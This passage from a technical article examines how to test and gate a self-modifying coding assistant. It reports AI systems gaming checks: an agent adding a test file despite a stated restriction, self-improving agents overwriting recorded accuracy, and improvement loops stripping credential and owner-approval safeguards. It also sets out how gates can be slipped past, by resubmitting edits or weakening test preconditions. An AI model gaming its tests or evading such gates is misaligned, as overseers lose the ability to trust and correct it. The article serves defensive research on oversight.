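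| The gate follows a link to a protected file | check, save, activate | limits |

A generator that never produces a crash would miss the second fault even in a million sequences, and a tester could not tell this from the number of passing tests. Finding the third fault also requires an edit that changes the notes and a sample job that depends on them.

The fourth fault shows why the suite compares the assistant's budget with the model's after every step. If it only checked that no more than three edits had gone through, the shortest failing sequence would have 13 operations instead of four.

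Planted faults can reveal large differences between generators. Keles and colleagues used a collection that includes 58 test tasks with faults planted in a program for red-black trees, a kind of self-balancing search tree. With generators that made random trees and discarded the invalid ones, all three libraries missed half the faults. With a generator that built each tree by inserting elements one at a time, QuickCheck found every fault within a second. Like the second generator, the assistant's suite reaches each state by running operations, which avoids inventing states that might be impossible.

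However, none of the assistant's five planted faults involves a sub-agent, so a test suite could catch all five and still miss a sub-agent that ignores the stop request.

### Tests that language models write

Writing good properties and generators takes skill and time, so researchers have asked language models to write them. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 a six-step procedure: identify the target, read its code and documentation, propose properties, write tests, run them and examine the failures, and report any real bugs. Across 100 Python packages, the agent produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56.

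The researchers reviewed 50 findings sampled from the 80% that a model had ranked highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting. Three patches have gone into the packages. One fixed a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, that sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution with no negative values. The agent could not always tell a bug from a deliberate choice. For example, it reported that a function for calculating Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers said this was because a different calendar was being used.

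Reports like these show how often an agent's claims are right, but not how many bugs it misses. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 365 bugs planted in 100 problems based on real Python libraries. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of them. The hardest bugs to find were those that only a sequence of calls or a comparison of several runs could expose. Averaged over eight models, recall was 66% for the simplest bugs and 51% for these. Most of the operator's invariants need tests that use such sequences or comparisons.

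The generator caused most of the sampled failures. In 31% of the sample, the test discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31% its range of values was too narrow to include them.

The instructions also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 4.8 found only 39.3% of the bugs when asked for a test that fails, because it stopped after the first failing test. When told to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, it found about 81%. An operator should therefore ask for a test of every clause in the contract. Using several models may also help, since all the combinations of model and prompt in the original experiment together reliably found 99.5% of the bugs.

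Python libraries are fairly easy to test, because a test can call their functions directly. In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues extended the work to ten programs, including databases, compilers and system software. They used the same kind of agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated reports others had filed independently. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected three and not yet decided on 68. They have fixed 23 of the confirmed bugs. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes or hangs. The rest concerned wrong results, which a test cannot detect without a suitable oracle.

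One of these tests resembles the assistant's suite. The agent read the manual of cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times, and wrote a 92-line model of its rules. Comparing the model with cronie revealed that a job scheduled for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, was also listed for midnight on Monday.

These figures describe bugs that survived several rounds of checking. In an earlier step, two of the researchers examined 30 failures from the agent's tests and found that only nine were real. If the coding assistant's gate used such tests unchecked, false alarms could block many good edits.

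Naziri and colleagues also found that properties are hard to test when the program doesn't show the relevant behaviour. Cronie does not report whether it has read a line as a setting or as a job. One test worked around this by writing 1,000 settings, the maximum, and checking whether the next line caused an error. For the coding assistant, it is easier to make the behaviour visible from the start, for instance by having the sandbox list every running process.

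In this study, 78% of the tests were based on properties stated in documentation. A model asked to test the assistant would likewise depend on the operator to write down what stopping, undoing and the limits mean.

### A system that writes its own tests

The coding assistant could write these tests too, but then the system that proposes an edit would also influence what counts as a failure. It could weaken the suite without deleting a test. For example, if it added the precondition "no edit is in progress" to `stop`, the suite would no longer generate the sequence in which the stop request is lost, and every sequence it did generate would pass.

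This can happen without intent to cheat, as the discarded inputs in PBT-Bench show. Naziri and colleagues describe a session in which the agent reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated the calls that caused the failure. They recommend that such agents record which inputs they exclude. Sometimes the agent does know the rule. *The Verification Horizon* describes a coding agent that acknowledged a restriction on modifying tests and then created a new file in the test folder.

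Self-modifying systems also make changes that distort their own results. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for edits, such as overwriting the recorded accuracy with 1.0, that make a version seem better than it is or break a rule about how the system handles its results. They planted harmful edits and similar harmless ones in real changes to measure how well language models detect the harmful ones. The models located between 24.8% and 86.7% of the harmful edits.

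The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Luna, which had located 74.9%, audit published runs. It flagged tampering in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6% of Hyperagents' rounds. Some of the flagged edits were made in the first ten rounds and were still present in the final best agent. The true rates may be lower, because the model also flagged 6.3% of the harmless planted edits, and a round can contain many edits, any of which could be wrongly flagged.

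The operator therefore needs some tests that the assistant can neither edit nor read. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a benchmark, SpecBench, that compares an agent's scores on visible tests of single features with its scores on hidden tests that combine those features. A large gap suggests that the agent has fitted its work to the visible tests. The operator could similarly let the assistant see tests of single operations but hide the generated sequences.

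The assistant can still add tests, just as it could add rules to the fixed checker, if the checker first confirms that the current version passes them. If the operator lets the assistant revise a generator, the checker can run both the old and revised suites against a secret set of planted faults and reject the revision if the revised suite misses any fault that the old one caught. This would expose the altered `stop` precondition if the lost stop request is one of the planted faults.

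Random tests are also more likely to pass a bad edit if the assistant can resubmit it. Suppose an edit contains a fault that appears in 3% of generated sequences. A suite of 100 sequences will miss the fault about 5% of the time, but if the assistant submits the same edit 20 times, the chance that it passes at least once is about 62%. The checker should therefore save every failing sequence and replay it whenever the assistant proposes another edit.

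## What happens over many accepted changes

Suppose the coding assistant's gate wrongly accepts only 1% of the edits that break an invariant. If the assistant proposes 100 such edits, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

With 300 such edits it is 95%. A single edit that removes the property breaks the induction, because later versions then build on a version without it. That version may stay in use for a long time, as when unsafe programs kept running because of their old test scores.

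The calculation assumes that the gate's errors are independent. If the gate instead has one blind spot, an assistant that happens to find it can use it to get changes past the gate every time.

Medical regulators face a similar problem with software that keeps learning after its approval. A series of approved updates can gradually make a product worse, which they call *bio-creep*. In simulations for *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), bio-creep regularly occurred under approval rules that did not limit the overall error rate. Two rules that limited this rate kept bio-creep under control and still approved most of the beneficial updates.

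### Error budgets

A gate with the same error rate for every edit will eventually accept a bad one if enough bad edits come up. To limit the total risk over an unlimited number of edits, the gate has to become stricter over time. Let $\alpha_k$ be the largest chance of a false acceptance allowed in the $k$-th test. The chance of any false acceptance is at most the sum of the $\alpha_k$, so the operator can choose a total, say 5%, and divide it among the tests.

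Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use this idea to replace the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical evidence. One of their schedules divides a total budget $\delta$ as follows:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right).$$

The first $K$ of these add up to $\delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{K+1}\right)$ because the terms in between cancel, so the total stays below $\delta$ however many tests there are. If the operator knows the maximum number of tests in advance, an equal split is simpler. The coding assistant may make 20 edits and try five candidates for each, so a budget of 5% allows 0.05% for each of the 100 candidates.

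Every test uses part of the budget, including those that end in rejection. The gate must reserve $\alpha_k$ before it sees any results, and a restart must not reset the count. Otherwise the assistant could get a fresh budget by crashing.

The gate must also decide when to stop testing a candidate. If it runs an ordinary significance test after every task and accepts as soon as the result looks good, it will accept far too many useless edits by chance. An *anytime-valid* test avoids this by treating the evidence as a bet. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of what it has on each task. After $n$ tasks it has

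$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i),$$

where $X_i$ is 1 if only the new version solves task $i$, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. If the new version is no better than the old one, the gate cannot expect to make money. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that $E_n$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. The gate can therefore look at the total after every task and accept the edit as soon as it reaches $1/\alpha_k$. Wu and colleagues spread the money over several values of $\lambda$, since nobody knows the best one beforehand.

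With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a budget of 5%, the first candidate has to reach a threshold of 40, which takes ten wins in a row. The hundredth has to reach about 202,000, which takes 31 wins in a row. The threshold is about 5,000 times higher, but the number of wins required is only about three times as large.

Wu and colleagues simulated 40 rounds of proposed changes to a numerical program without a budget, and repeated this 2,000 times. In 76.5% of the runs at one of two accuracy settings, a gate that accepted any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks adopted at least one that was not an improvement. This figure includes harmless changes, because the researchers also count a change with no effect as an error.

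Their guarantee applies to a declared score and doesn't cover the operator's invariants. If the score is the number of bugs fixed, an edit that fixes more bugs but removes the stop listener counts as an improvement, so accepting it would not be an error. The operator needs a separate test in which the error is accepting an assistant that ignores, say, at least 1% of stop requests. Requiring 300 clean stop tests, as in the earlier calculation, limits the probability of that error to 5%. Limiting it to 0.05% requires about 760 clean tests.

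### A schedule with no last test

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, by Biswa Sengupta, uses a slower schedule for an agent that may keep editing itself indefinitely:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{Z\,k\,\ln^2(k+1)}, \qquad Z \approx 3.39.$$

The constant $Z \approx 3.39$ makes the sum equal to $\delta$. Setting $Z$ to 2, which looks like the obvious choice, would make the sum $1.69\delta$, so a nominal 5% would really be about 8.5%.

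With a total of 5%, the two schedules allow the following error rates:

| Test | $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ | Sengupta's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 0.026% |
| 100th | 0.00050% | 0.00069% |
| 1,000th | 0.0000050% | 0.000031% |

Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee holds when the agent itself proposes the edits. An agent that has seen many decisions may learn what the gate tends to accept. An accepted edit can also change the tasks and data on which the gate judges later edits. Sengupta subtracts a correction for this from the estimated gain, but the correction depends on how strongly edits shift the data, and nobody can estimate that with guaranteed accuracy during the run. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes the same weakness in earlier error budgets for medical software, which control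 the error rate only if the data come from one unchanging source.

Sengupta's gate also accepts an edit if the lower bound on its gain is at least minus some tolerance. If the tolerance is above zero, each accepted edit can make the agent slightly worse without counting as an error. These losses can add up (bio-creep) even if the gate stays within its error budget.

The experiments provide little evidence about how the gate works in practice. Sengupta switched it off in the full system because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes, while the rest of the system needed about seven. When Sengupta ran the gate without the other methods, it accepted no edits.

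That run still solved 36 of 52 software tasks, while the control run solved 29. The gate had changed nothing, so both runs used the same configuration and the seven-task difference was due to chance. Sengupta credits the full system with a gain of five tasks over the same control, but that gain could also be due to chance.

### A ceiling on accepted improvements

A gate can always keep its total risk low by rejecting nearly everything. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, by Arsenios Scrivens, asks whether it can keep the risk low and still let the system improve without end. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the gate accepts the $n$-th proposal if it is unsafe, and $\text{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens requires

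$$\sum_n \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_n \text{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

The first condition keeps the total risk finite. Under the second, there is no limit on how many good changes the gate will accept on average.

Many gates give each proposal some kind of score and accept it if the score is high enough. Scrivens calls these classifiers. If safe and unsafe proposals can have the same scores, then under some technical conditions

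$$\text{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\,\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and $C$ depends on how much the scores overlap. For example, suppose that both kinds of proposal have bell-shaped distributions of scores with the same spread, and the averages are one standard deviation apart. Scrivens calls this a separation of 1. One valid choice of constants is then $C \approx 2.72$ and $\beta = 2/3$. A gate that accepts 0.1% of unsafe proposals can accept at most 2.7% of safe ones.

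If the allowed risk shrinks as $0.05/n^2$, the right-hand side shrinks as $n^{-4/3}$, and its sum over all $n$ is about 1.3. So even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept only one or two on average, no matter how long it ran.

Scrivens also calculates the best possible result for a fixed number of proposals $N$ and a total risk $B$. It is best to divide the risk equally, which gives

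$$U^* = N \cdot \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the separation and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With a million proposals, $B = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$:

1. Each proposal gets a risk of one in a million.
2. On the bell curve, this corresponds to a cutoff 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score.
3. The average safe score is one standard deviation higher, so the cutoff is 3.75 above it.
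4. About 0.0087% of safe proposals score that high, which is 87 out of a million.

For 100 proposals the ceiling is about 9, and for 10,000 it is 33. A total risk of 1 still allows a 63% chance of at least one false acceptance if all the proposals are unsafe, the same as for the gate at the start of this section. Lowering the total risk to 0.05 reduces the ceiling for a million proposals from 87 to about 8.

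The asymptotic theorem covers risks that shrink at least as fast as $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1, but not slower schedules such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, the form Sengupta uses. The ceiling for a fixed number of proposals still applies to these slower schedules.

Both results assume that the gate's evidence never improves, but an operator can improve it by running more tests. Suppose a separation of 1 comes from one batch of independent tests. Separation grows with the square root of the number of tests, so running 23 batches per proposal would raise it to about 4.8 and raise the ceiling from 87 to about half a million. This is why Wu and colleagues' gate can keep accepting improvements while its error rate shrinks. But more tests help only if unsafe edits behave differently from safe ones in those tests. For example, a thousand stop tests that never involve a sub-agent will not expose a sub-agent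 that ignores stop requests.

### Verified balls

Scrivens proposes to escape the ceiling with a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. It starts from a version whose parameters $\theta_0$ are known to be safe with some margin $m$. For a robot, $m$ could be the shortest distance to any obstacle on a fixed set of routes. The gate also needs a number $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, such that moving the parameters by a distance $x$ never changes the robot's path by more than $Lx$. It then accepts a new version $\theta$ if

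$$\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert < r = \frac{m}{L}.$$

Within this ball, the path changes by less than $L \cdot m/L = m$, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle on those routes. The gate makes no false acceptances, and checking a distance takes almost no time. When the system nears the edge of the ball, someone can verify its current version and draw a new ball around it.

Scrivens calculated $L$ mathematically for small control networks with up to 17,408 parameters. For the language model GPT-2, Scrivens changed only an add-on with 147,456 parameters. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, compared with 16.3 at the start. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and the gate accepted an estimated 35.2% of all safe changes.

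The guarantee for GPT-2 is conditional because Scrivens estimated $L$ by taking measurements in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five. If perplexity rises faster in some untested direction, the ball may contain unsafe versions. The 50 successes add little reassurance because none came close to the safety limit. Perplexity rose by at most about 0.05 inside the ball, when a rise of 16.3 was allowed.

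An estimated $L$ did fail in another experiment. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) chained ten balls together to improve a simulated robot arm that had to avoid obstacles. In one of five runs, the gate accepted six unsafe versions in 400 checks.

### Does the gain come from proof or from information?

Scrivens concludes that gates for self-improving systems should verify changes rather than classify them, but the two kinds of gate use different information. The ball gate compares every parameter with those of a known safe version, whereas the theorem's classifier uses a score in which safe and unsafe changes overlap. A classifier whose score was the distance from $\theta_0$ could also accept everything closer than $r$ without any false acceptances, so the ball gate is in effect a classifier with a very good score. The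 theorem would not apply to such a classifier, because no unsafe version is that close to $\theta_0$.

Information alone does not seem to be enough, though. Scrivens tested eighteen classifiers on a controller with 240 parameters. Ten of them received all 240 as input, and all ten still accepted unsafe changes. One neural network classified all 1,000 of its training examples correctly but got many new ones wrong. The parameters determine whether the controller is safe, but a classifier has only examples from which to estimate the boundary. The ball gate also uses a limit on how fast behaviour can change, which the examples don't show. The proof matters because it connects the parameter values to whether the controller is safe.

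The size of the advantage is harder to judge because the gates were tested on different changes. The classifiers were tested on fairly large random changes, only about 19% of which were safe. The ball gate would accept fewer than one in a million changes of that size. Scrivens tested it on changes about 30 times smaller. It accepted all 500 and none was unsafe, so a gate that accepted every change would have done equally well.

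A ball is also only as reliable as the test used to judge its centre safe. Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, and checked it with ten adversarial prompts whenever it left the current ball. The model passed all 42 checks. With 50 prompts instead of ten, it failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final model was unsafe by that test. The ball gate accepted about the same share of steps both times (79% and 75.5%).

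Distance is of little use for the coding assistant because it edits text, where a small change can reverse the meaning of a rule. But comparing the bytes of closed files works in a similar way. It can establish with practically no chance of error that the supervisor has not changed, so it uses none of the error budget. The operator can then save the budget for properties that only tests can assess, such as whether a restored version behaves as before.

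### Safeguards that hide each other

An error budget relies on a bad edit looking at least slightly worse in some test. The credential experiment by So and colleagues covers a case where it may not look worse. In that experiment, four overlapping safeguards tell the agent not to use other people's logins. The researchers call a harness *protected* if it causes harm in at most 5% of tasks with a trap, and a deletion *masked* if the harness is protected both before and after it.

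The new harm from a masked deletion can be at most 5%, because that is the most the new harness causes in total. A batch of 40 tasks contained about four traps, so it would reveal the deletion with a probability of at most

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%.$$

Such deletions caused new harm in only about 1.6% of trap tasks, so four trap tasks would reveal the harm about 6% of the time. The gate's result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the deletion helps the agent finish its work.

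What the harness loses is *margin*, the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would leave it unprotected. If $T$ is the current set of safeguards and $h(T')$ the rate of harm with only the safeguards in $T'$, then

$$m(T) = \min\{\,|T \setminus T'| : T' \subseteq T,\ h(T') > 0.05\,\}.$$

With the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either naming the owner of each note or checking a credential before using it was enough to protect the agent. The original harness had a margin of 2 because both safeguards would have to be removed to leave the agent unprotected. After one is removed, the agent behaves much as before, but its protection depends entirely on the other.

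So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules in two environments. In 393 of them, a program proposed deleting one safeguard at a time, usually over eight rounds, and in the other 18 a language model rewrote the text freely. Five of the rules compare as follows in the credential experiment, with six loops each:

| The gate accepts an edit if | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
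|---|---|---|---|
| it solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| and causes no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| and passes 120 extra runs with traps | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| it solves more tasks, and stays protected without any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| the gain is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Every harness stayed safe with DeepSeek in the 120 extra runs, but five of the six ended with a margin of 1. The lost margin mattered when the researchers switched to Qwen3-30B, a weaker model that relies mainly on the owner's name. The harness in the earlier example had lost three safeguards, including the owner's name, which explains its misuse rate of 57.5%. Two stronger models misused credentials in at most 5% of runs with the same harness, so a lost margin does not always lead to harm.

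The first rule fails mostly because of noise. It accepted edits that changed nothing about 40% of the time, so it also accepted deletions that looked harmless. The significance test in the last row prevents most of this, but its errors also accumulate over many rounds. In a simulation with this test, the chance that a harness had lost its protection was 0.5% after eight rounds, 21% after 64 and 79% after 200. An anytime-valid test reduced the 200-round figure to 12%. Dividing an error budget among the rounds reduced it to practically zero, but by round 64 the gate accepted an edit worth 27.5 percentage points only 4% of the time.

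### Why larger batches admitted more deletions

In the second environment, the agent deletes old entries from a simulated computer service, and one safeguard is an instruction to ask the owner first. Following the safeguards uses up steps, and with only three steps per task, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Removing a safeguard can therefore be a real improvement by the gate's standard, so a gate that gets better at detecting real improvements becomes more likely to accept the removal.

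So and colleagues demonstrated this by controlling how many tasks the safeguard made the agent fail. In one version, the owner did not answer in some tasks, so asking first made the agent fail about 15% of all tasks. The gate's test counts only the tasks that exactly one of the two harnesses solves, and calculates how likely the result would be if a coin toss decided each one. In a batch of 20, the harness without the safeguard wins about three more tasks and loses none. This is as likely as three heads in a row, or 12.5%, so the gate rejects the deletion. In a batch of 40, it wins about six, which has a 1.6% chance, so the gate accepts the deletion. In the experiment, all six loops with 20-task batches stayed protected and all six with 40-task batches lost their protection.

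When the safeguard made only about 3% of tasks fail, five of six loops still lost protection with 120 tasks per batch, but none did with 40 tasks per batch. The exact figure is uncertain because the 120-task batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60.

An error budget helps little here, because the agent does solve more tasks after the accepted changes and there is no statistical error to prevent. In simulations with three steps per task, the chance of losing protection within 200 rounds was 84% with the ordinary significance test and still 60% when the gate divided an error budget among the rounds.

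### Freezing safeguards and removing them one at a time

One remedy is to make the safety text uneditable. In four loops where a language model could rewrite the rest of the harness, this preserved all the safeguards. The final harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks on average, more than under any other gate rule with free rewriting, and misused credentials in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. In the clean-up environment, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops protected, but the agent's task success rate was about five percentage points lower than under the first rule.

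Freezing works only if the operator knows which text matters. One of the four harnesses gained a tip, outside the frozen part, that discouraged extra account checks. The researchers also tried GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts. It left the credential rules untouched in all three runs, but in two of them it rewrote the notes template to tell the agent to log in with the stored credentials. With those two harnesses, DeepSeek still followed the rules and caused no harm, but Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original.

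The other remedy is to test each candidate with each safeguard removed in turn, and to accept it only if it remains protected every time. This is similar to planting faults in a program to check its tests. In the credential experiment, this gate kept all six harnesses protected without reducing task success. In the clean-up environment it also kept all six protected, but the agent solved about 35 percentage points fewer tasks because the gate preserved safeguards that took up the agent's limited steps.

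These tests can be wrong as well. The gate used 30 runs for each removed safeguard and allowed at most one harmful result, so a harness with a true harm rate of 10% would pass about 18% of the time. The gate also checked only whether whole safeguards were still needed and working together. In all three loops where a language model rewrote the text freely, the gate accepted a weaker version of the rule about checking credentials.

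So and colleagues designed these experiments to stress-test the gates, and they planted most of the deletions. The results therefore show how a gate can lose safeguards, but not how often this happens in deployed systems. In several other test environments, strong models avoided the harm even without written safeguards.

### Safe now, and safe if one part fails

For the operator's invariants, there are two properties to check. Let $I(v)$ mean that version $v$ satisfies the invariant, and let $v \setminus s$ be that version with safeguard $s$ removed:

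$$\text{safe now: } I(v) \qquad\qquad \text{safe if one part fails: } I(v \setminus s) \text{ for every safeguard } s.$$

The gate has to test the system with all its safeguards in place and with each one disabled in turn. A system with only one working safeguard can pass every ordinary test and fail as soon as that safeguard breaks. A system could also, though this is less likely, be safe with any one safeguard missing but unsafe with all of them in place, because safeguards can interfere with each other. In the credential experiment, harm occurred in 0.8% of trap tasks with the credential check alone and in 2.5% with both the check and a general warning, although the difference may be due to chance.

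Suppose the coding assistant has both a stop listener in its own code and an external supervisor that ends its processes. An edit that deletes the listener saves computing time and passes every ordinary stop test, because the supervisor still works. To detect the loss, the gate has to switch the supervisor off in the sandbox, send a stop request and check whether the assistant halts. It should then repeat the test with the supervisor on and the listener disabled.

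The same approach works for the other invariants. If the operator keeps two copies of the archive, the gate can make each one unavailable in turn and try to restore an old version from the other. If both file permissions and the fixed checker protect the closed files, the gate can switch off one protection at a time and submit a forbidden edit. These tests have to run in a sandbox, because an assistant whose safeguards are switched off could do real damage.

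Removing one safeguard at a time will not reveal a fault that disables several at once. For example, the listener and the supervisor might both receive stop requests over the same network connection, so the operator also has to test what happens when that connection fails. Replacing the language model can also weaken all the written safeguards at once. When So and colleagues ran the removal tests with Qwen3-30B instead of DeepSeek, the gate accepted none of the deletions. An operator who may later switch to a cheaper model should run these tests with that model too before accepting the edit.
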